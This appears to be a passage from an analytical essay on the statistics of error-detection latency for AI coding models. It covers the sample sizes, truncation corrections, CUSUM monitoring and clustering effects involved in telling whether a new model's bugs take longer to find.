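For errors, one unit of exposure could be a month of ordinary searching. Suppose nobody searches in July, and in August a new scanner makes discovery three times as likely as usual. An error made at the start of January and found at the end of August has a latency of eight months but an exposure of 6 + 0 + 3, or nine units. If the hazard is 5% per unit, errors take 20 months on average to find with ordinary searching. If the team keeps using the scanner, the errors still hidden will take another 6.7 months on average. With this method, a team can use what it learned under old conditions to predict latency under new ones.

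Discovery exposure and reporting exposure need to be measured separately. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) recounts that the curl project accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 because its maintainers wanted a rest. Reporting exposure was close to zero that month, but outsiders could keep searching and save their findings for August, so discovery exposure may not have fallen at all.

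Crevecoeur and colleagues could estimate the length of a Sunday from reporting dates alone, because their eight years of data included more than 400 Sundays. A particular AI model is released only once, and slow improvement across many models runs into the age–period–cohort problem. A software team would therefore need its own record of search effort, listing:

- the date of each scan, and the tool and model version
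- the files it covered and the kinds of error it looked for
- the number of runs or their cost, including runs that found nothing
- the hours people spent reviewing code and checking the tool's findings

Carlini and colleagues report some of the search effort for OpenBSD, where about a thousand runs cost under $20,000. Cost alone isn't an adequate measure of that effort, because a dollar buys more searching with a better model. Their agents also began with the files most likely to contain flaws, so each file would need its own measure of how much it was searched. Nobody could compile a full record of the searches of curl. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has said officially which model its scanning service uses or how often it rescans, and other people who report flaws rarely name their tools.

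Exposure may also need to be measured separately for different kinds of error. In the example with easy and hard errors, the sweep found half of each kind in a month. Ordinary searching would take 69 months to find half of the hard errors but only three weeks to find half of the easy ones, so no single adjusted length for that month fits both. The model can give each kind its own exposure if the analyst can tell the kinds apart. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify, so even many such scans might add almost nothing to the exposure of a fault in how a shop rounds its sales tax.

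## How long before a lengthening of latency becomes visible?

If errors start taking 25% longer to find, the change can take months or years to show, and longest where detection is already slow. Suppose two AI models each make 100 errors a month, and people take 12 months on average to find the first model's errors and 15 months to find the second's. An analyst who knew about every hidden error would need about 10 months of records to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the averages were 60 and 75 months, the analyst would need about 22 months of records. An analyst with only a bug tracker would need about 31 months in the first case and eight years in the second.

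### How many discoveries does a comparison need?

The precision of a comparison depends mainly on how many errors people have found, not on how many the models have made. Schoenfeld's formula, from the early 1980s, gives the number of discoveries needed:

d = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / [p(1 − p)(ln HR)²]

HR is the hazard ratio between the two groups, and p is the share of all errors that belong to one of them. α is the chance of a false alarm when the groups don't differ, and 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. With equal groups and a hazard ratio of 0.8, d is 7.85/(0.25 × 0.0498), or about 631.

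The table assumes constant hazards and 100 errors a month in each group. The last two columns give the wait until the required discovery.

| Hazard ratio | Increase in mean latency | Discoveries needed | Wait if the shorter mean is 12 months | Wait if the shorter mean is 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 2,829 | 25 months | 48 months |
| 0.8 | 25% | 631 | 10 months | 22 months |
| 0.67 | 50% | 191 | 6 months | 12 months |
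| 0.5 | 100% | 66 | 3 months | 7 months |

Latency doesn't appear in the formula. *Event-driven type design for clinical trials with recurrent events* (2026) explains that researchers can therefore set a target number of events and run the analysis when they reach it, however long that takes. To plan a trial's size, they also need to know what share of patients will have the event. *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025) works through a heart-failure trial with a hazard ratio of about 0.85, which needs 1,156 deaths or hospitalisations for 80% power. About 54% of patients would have one during the trial, so the trial needs roughly 2,140 patients.

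Detecting a difference takes more discoveries when the groups are unequal in size. If only a tenth of the errors come from the second model, detecting a hazard ratio of 0.8 takes 1,752 discoveries, compared with 631 for equal groups. The formula is also less accurate in such cases. *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference from observational data* (2026) tested it on a colon cancer trial in which treatment reduced the death rate. When treated patients made up a third of the total, the recommended sample gave less power than intended. A newly adopted model whose errors surface slowly would likewise be the smaller group with the lower event rate, so a team should plan for more discoveries than the formula recommends.

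### From discoveries to months

If a group makes n errors a month and their mean latency is μ, the expected number of discoveries after t months is

n[t − μ(1 − e^(−t/μ))]

While t is short compared with μ, this count is close to nt²/(2μ). The count grows with the square of time because there are more hidden errors to find each month. A mean latency five times as long therefore makes the wait only about twice as long, and a team that makes four times as many errors waits about half as long.

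With mean latencies of 60 and 75 months, people have found only 15% of the errors by the 631st discovery. The comparison relies on those quick discoveries and assumes the same hazard ratio for the other 85%. If the second model's errors are harder to find than the first's only after two years, 22 months of records can't reveal the difference.

A team that knows an older model's hazard precisely from a long record of its errors needs only 158 discoveries from the new model to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8. That takes about 7.5 months if the new model's mean latency is 15 months, and 16 months if it is 75 months. But people found the old errors with older tools, so a change in search effort could hide a change in the errors or be mistaken for one.

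### How much longer does it take with found errors alone?

All these waits assume that the analyst knows about every error from the day someone makes it. Hardly any real records meet that standard, except those of errors a team planted itself. With a bug tracker, the analyst has to use the likelihood for right-truncated data, f(t)/F(T), and each discovery then provides much less information.

Deemer and Votaw (1955), in *Estimation of Parameters of Truncated or Censored Exponential Distributions*, worked out how precise such estimates are, with bombing accuracy and product-lifetime tests in mind. Liu, Gu and Han (2024), in *Estimating journey time for two-point vehicle re-identification survey with limited observable scope*, apply the same theory to trucks that observers identify by number plate at two points on a road. A truck that reaches the second point after recording ends is missing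 from the matched data, just as an undetected error is missing from a bug tracker.

For an exponential distribution, let x be T divided by the mean latency, where T is the time from an error's origin to the date of analysis. The information in one found error, as a fraction of what a discovery in a fully followed record would give, is

1 − x²eˣ/(eˣ − 1)²

An error counts as 2% of a discovery if it was made half a mean latency ago, 8% if it was made one mean latency ago, and 50% if it was made three mean latencies ago. A recent error counts for little because it can be on the list only if its latency was short. Assuming a steady 100 errors a month in each group, adding up these fractions gives the following waits to reach the same power as before.

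| Mean latencies | Every error known | Only found errors listed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 24 months | 3 months (66 discoveries) | 21 months (1,750 discoveries) |
| 12 and 15 months | 10 months (631 discoveries) | 31 months (3,800 discoveries) |
| 60 and 75 months | 22 months (631 discoveries) | 96 months (9,000 discoveries) |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the analyst knows that the latencies are exponential. Liu, Gu and Han's simplest model also assumes that trucks arrive at a steady rate. Assuming that errors also occur at a steady rate shortens the 31 months only to about 30.

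A French study of drug side effects shows how little a small truncated sample can establish. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* analyses 64 cases of lymphoma in patients who had taken a type of anti-inflammatory drug. The uncorrected mean delay was 135 weeks. Correcting for truncation and assuming an exponential distribution raised it to 581 weeks, with a 95% interval from 264 to 7,528. If the researchers had followed every patient until the lymphoma appeared, 64 cases would have given the mean to within about 25%. Assuming a log-logistic distribution, which is also common, raised the interval's upper limit to 1.8 trillion weeks.

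### Fixed windows

A simpler measure is the share of each month's errors that people find within 90 days. It needs no assumption about the tail. The analyst can compare a month from last year with one from this year if both ended at least 90 days ago.

But the measure ignores every discovery after day 90. With mean latencies of 12 and 15 months, people find 22.1% and 18.1% of errors within three months. Detecting this difference takes about 1,580 errors from each model. The models take 16 months to make that many, and the last errors take another three months to reach the cutoff, so the team waits 19 months, compared with 10 when the analyst uses every discovery. With means of 60 and 75 months, the shares are 4.9% and 3.9%, and the wait is more than six years.

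Calculating the share of errors found within 90 days also requires knowing how many errors the agents made. A team that doesn't know this total can divide by the number of changes instead. If one change in ten contains an error, people find an error within 90 days in 2.2% of the first model's changes and 1.8% of the second's. The wait before the lengthening becomes visible rises to about 22 months. The result is also ambiguous, because the share would fall by the same amount if the second model made 18% fewer errors and latency stayed the same.

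Restricted mean survival time uses more of the information inside the window. *Covariate-adjusted Group Sequential Comparisons of Restricted Mean Survival Times* (2025) defines it as the area under the survival curve up to a chosen time τ. For errors, this is the average time they stay hidden during their first τ days, counting any error still hidden at τ as τ days. The measure is easy to explain because it is in days, and it doesn't require a constant hazard ratio.

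*Beyond Fixed Restriction Time* (2025) stresses that the choice of τ has a large effect. If errors from the two models have mean latencies of 12 and 15 months, their restricted means differ by only two days over three months and by about 20 days over a year. A manager who reads "two days longer" could easily be reassured when the true difference is three months. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab used a τ of 150 days for lines of code, the longest period for which they could follow every line. Agents' lines stayed unmodified for an average of 2.2 days longer than people's within that period (interval −3.4 to 7.9), which is compatible with a large difference later on.

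### Checking every month

Schoenfeld's formula assumes that the analyst tests the data once, at the planned number of discoveries, but a team with a dashboard will look every month. If the team runs an ordinary 5% test at ten equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%.

ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *The Safe Logrank Test*, offer a version of the log-rank test that allows any number of looks. Suppose the two models have equal numbers of hidden errors. If their errors are equally easy to find, the next discovery has a 50% chance of coming from the second model. If the second model's hazard is 0.8 times the first's, the chance is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. The analyst keeps a running product that starts at 1, and multiplies it by 0.44/0.5 for each discovery from the second model and by 0.56/0.5 for each from the first.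 If the hazards are in fact equal, the chance that the product ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40.

That threshold matches the usual 5% test, which allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each direction. If the hazard ratio really is 0.8, the product takes about 600 discoveries on average to reach 40, and a team would need to plan for about 850 to have 80% power. The test needs these extra discoveries, but it lets the team stop early or continue past the planned end without invalidating the result.

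Hospitals have a related problem, since they want to know quickly if a surgical unit's results get worse. One solution is a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence of a change and starts again from zero whenever the evidence points the other way. Biswas and Kalbfleisch published a version for survival times in 2008. Gomon, Nelissen and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, explain it and extend it. To watch for a 20% fall in the discovery hazard, an analyst would update the chart like this:

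new value = old value + 0.2 × (expected discoveries) − 0.223 × (actual discoveries)

Each month, the team adds 0.2 times the expected number of discoveries to the chart's value and subtracts 0.223 (−ln 0.8) times the actual number. The value can't go below zero. The team calculates the expected number from the old hazard and the ages of the items under observation. If it expects 100 discoveries in a month and makes 100, the chart falls by 2.3, or to zero if the value was already below 2.3. If it makes only 80, the chart rises by 2.2. The team investigates when the chart crosses a threshold.

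With 100 expected discoveries a month and a threshold of 5, false alarms occur about once every five and a half years, and the chart detects a 20% fall after about two months. With only 10 expected discoveries a month, lowering the threshold to 3 would keep false alarms to about one every six years, but detecting the same fall would take about 10 months. A team that follows changes instead of errors can use the same chart, but an alarm could then also mean that the agents are making fewer errors.

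These delays assume that the hazard falls for every hidden error at once, as it might if a company cut its reviewers' hours. If a new model makes errors that are harder to notice, the hazard is lower only for the new errors, and for months most of the errors discovered will still be old ones. Tran, Kvaløy and Kørner (2026) simulated both cases in *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs*, for a cancer registry with 250 new patients a year. They set the threshold so that the chance of a false alarm over ten years was 5%, and changed the hazard after five years.

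| Fall in the hazard | Alarm raised if all patients are affected | Alarm raised if only new patients are affected |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 64% |
| 10% | 43% | 24% |

The chart also works best if the analyst guesses the size of the change correctly. In simulations of large hospitals, *CGR-CUSUM* set each chart to give a false alarm about every 15 years. When the failure rate rose by 40%, a chart designed for that increase took an average of 205 days to react, and one designed for an 80% increase took 240. When the rate rose by only 20%, the same two charts took 409 and 639 days. Gomon and colleagues' own chart estimates the size of the increase from the data. Its reaction time was usually between those of the other two for small increases and shorter for large ones.

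They also compared the methods on hip replacements at 97 Dutch hospitals. Once a year, the Dutch registry checks what share of implants failed within a year of surgery. Among the hospitals this check had flagged in the first three years, the Biswas–Kalbfleisch chart typically signalled 15 months earlier. It was also seven months faster than a monthly chart that used the same one-year outcome and so had to wait a year to count each operation. However, it did not flag two of the hospitals and flagged one that the yearly check had not, and nobody knew which hospitals really had a problem.

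All these charts need a reliable baseline. Tran and colleagues found that fitting the wrong kind of curve to past data could raise a planned false-alarm rate of 5% to about 10%. They also describe an adjustment for late records in registries that record a patient only after the patient has died or left the study. Every patient in such a registry eventually appears, but a hidden error may never appear in a bug tracker, so the baseline would have to allow for truncation and for growth in the volume of work.

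### One mistake in many places

Schoenfeld's formula counts independent discoveries, but people tend to find copies of the same mistake together. If a model misreads a tax rule and repeats the mistake in ten invoices, the ten rows in the bug tracker provide little more information than one row would.

Suppose that of every 100 errors, 90 are separate mistakes and ten are copies of one mistake that are always found together. The number of discoveries needed is then multiplied by (90 × 1² + 10²)/100, or 1.9. Detecting a hazard ratio of 0.8 takes about 1,200 discoveries instead of 631, and if mean latency lengthens from 12 months to 15, the wait before the change is visible grows from 10 months to 15. If 50 of the 100 errors were copies of one mistake, the factor would be 25.5.

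*Will It Survive?* illustrates how strong clustering can be. Later commits had changed more than 150,000 of the lines that Rahman, Begoug and Shihab followed. Yet when every line counts equally, their interval for the hazard ratio is 0.69 to 1.20, about as wide as 200 independent events in two equal groups would give. Part of the loss of precision comes from comparing lines only within projects, but much of it comes from a few huge pull requests. In their main survival curves, which weight pull requests equally, the late drops at day 223 for supervised assistants and day 313 for Devin each come from a single pull request.

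Clustering can also hide a slowdown on a CUSUM chart. Each discovery lowers the chart described above by 0.223, so finding one mistake in 20 places lowers it by about 4.5, almost as much as the threshold of 5. The team could count those 20 discoveries as one if its records show that they have the same cause. Alternatively, it could use a frailty model, which gives each group of related cases a shared factor that raises or lowers all their hazards. *Risk-adjusted CUSUM control charts for shared frailty survival models* uses such a model in a chart for hip replacements. For errors, grouping by pull request or project isn't enough, because one model can make the same mistake in thousands of projects.

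### When the model is replaced first

A team may stop using a model before it has made enough errors for a comparison. Two models that each make 100 errors a month for three months produce 600 errors in total. Even if all 600 were eventually discovered, the team would not reach the 631 discoveries it needs to detect a hazard ratio of 0.8.

If the team uses both models for four months, it has 800 errors. With mean latencies of 12 and 15 months, it makes the 631st discovery 23 months after the start, when it hasn't used either model for 19 months. The result may still help the team maintain the old code, but it comes too late to influence the choice between the two models. If the team knew about every error, a difference as large as 12 months versus 24 would show within four months.

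This limit already affects published studies. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab could follow lines written by supervised assistants for at most 281 days, because the assistants' earliest pull request was merged in late March 2025 and the study ended in December. They also had only 44 pull requests by Cursor and 31 by Claude Code. A product can also change models without changing its name, so a cohort labelled with that name may combine several models.

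A team that compares each release only with the previous one can miss a steady decline in the hazard. Suppose each new model's errors have a hazard 5% lower than its predecessor's. Detecting one such step takes about 11,900 discoveries, which few teams would have. Comparing the first model with the fifth, whose hazard is 19% lower, takes about 750. But those two models' errors come from different periods, so a better scanning tool could hide the decline. A team could guard against this by giving a random tenth of its tasks to the older model for as long as it remains available. Because the split is uneven, the comparison would then need about 2,100 discoveries.
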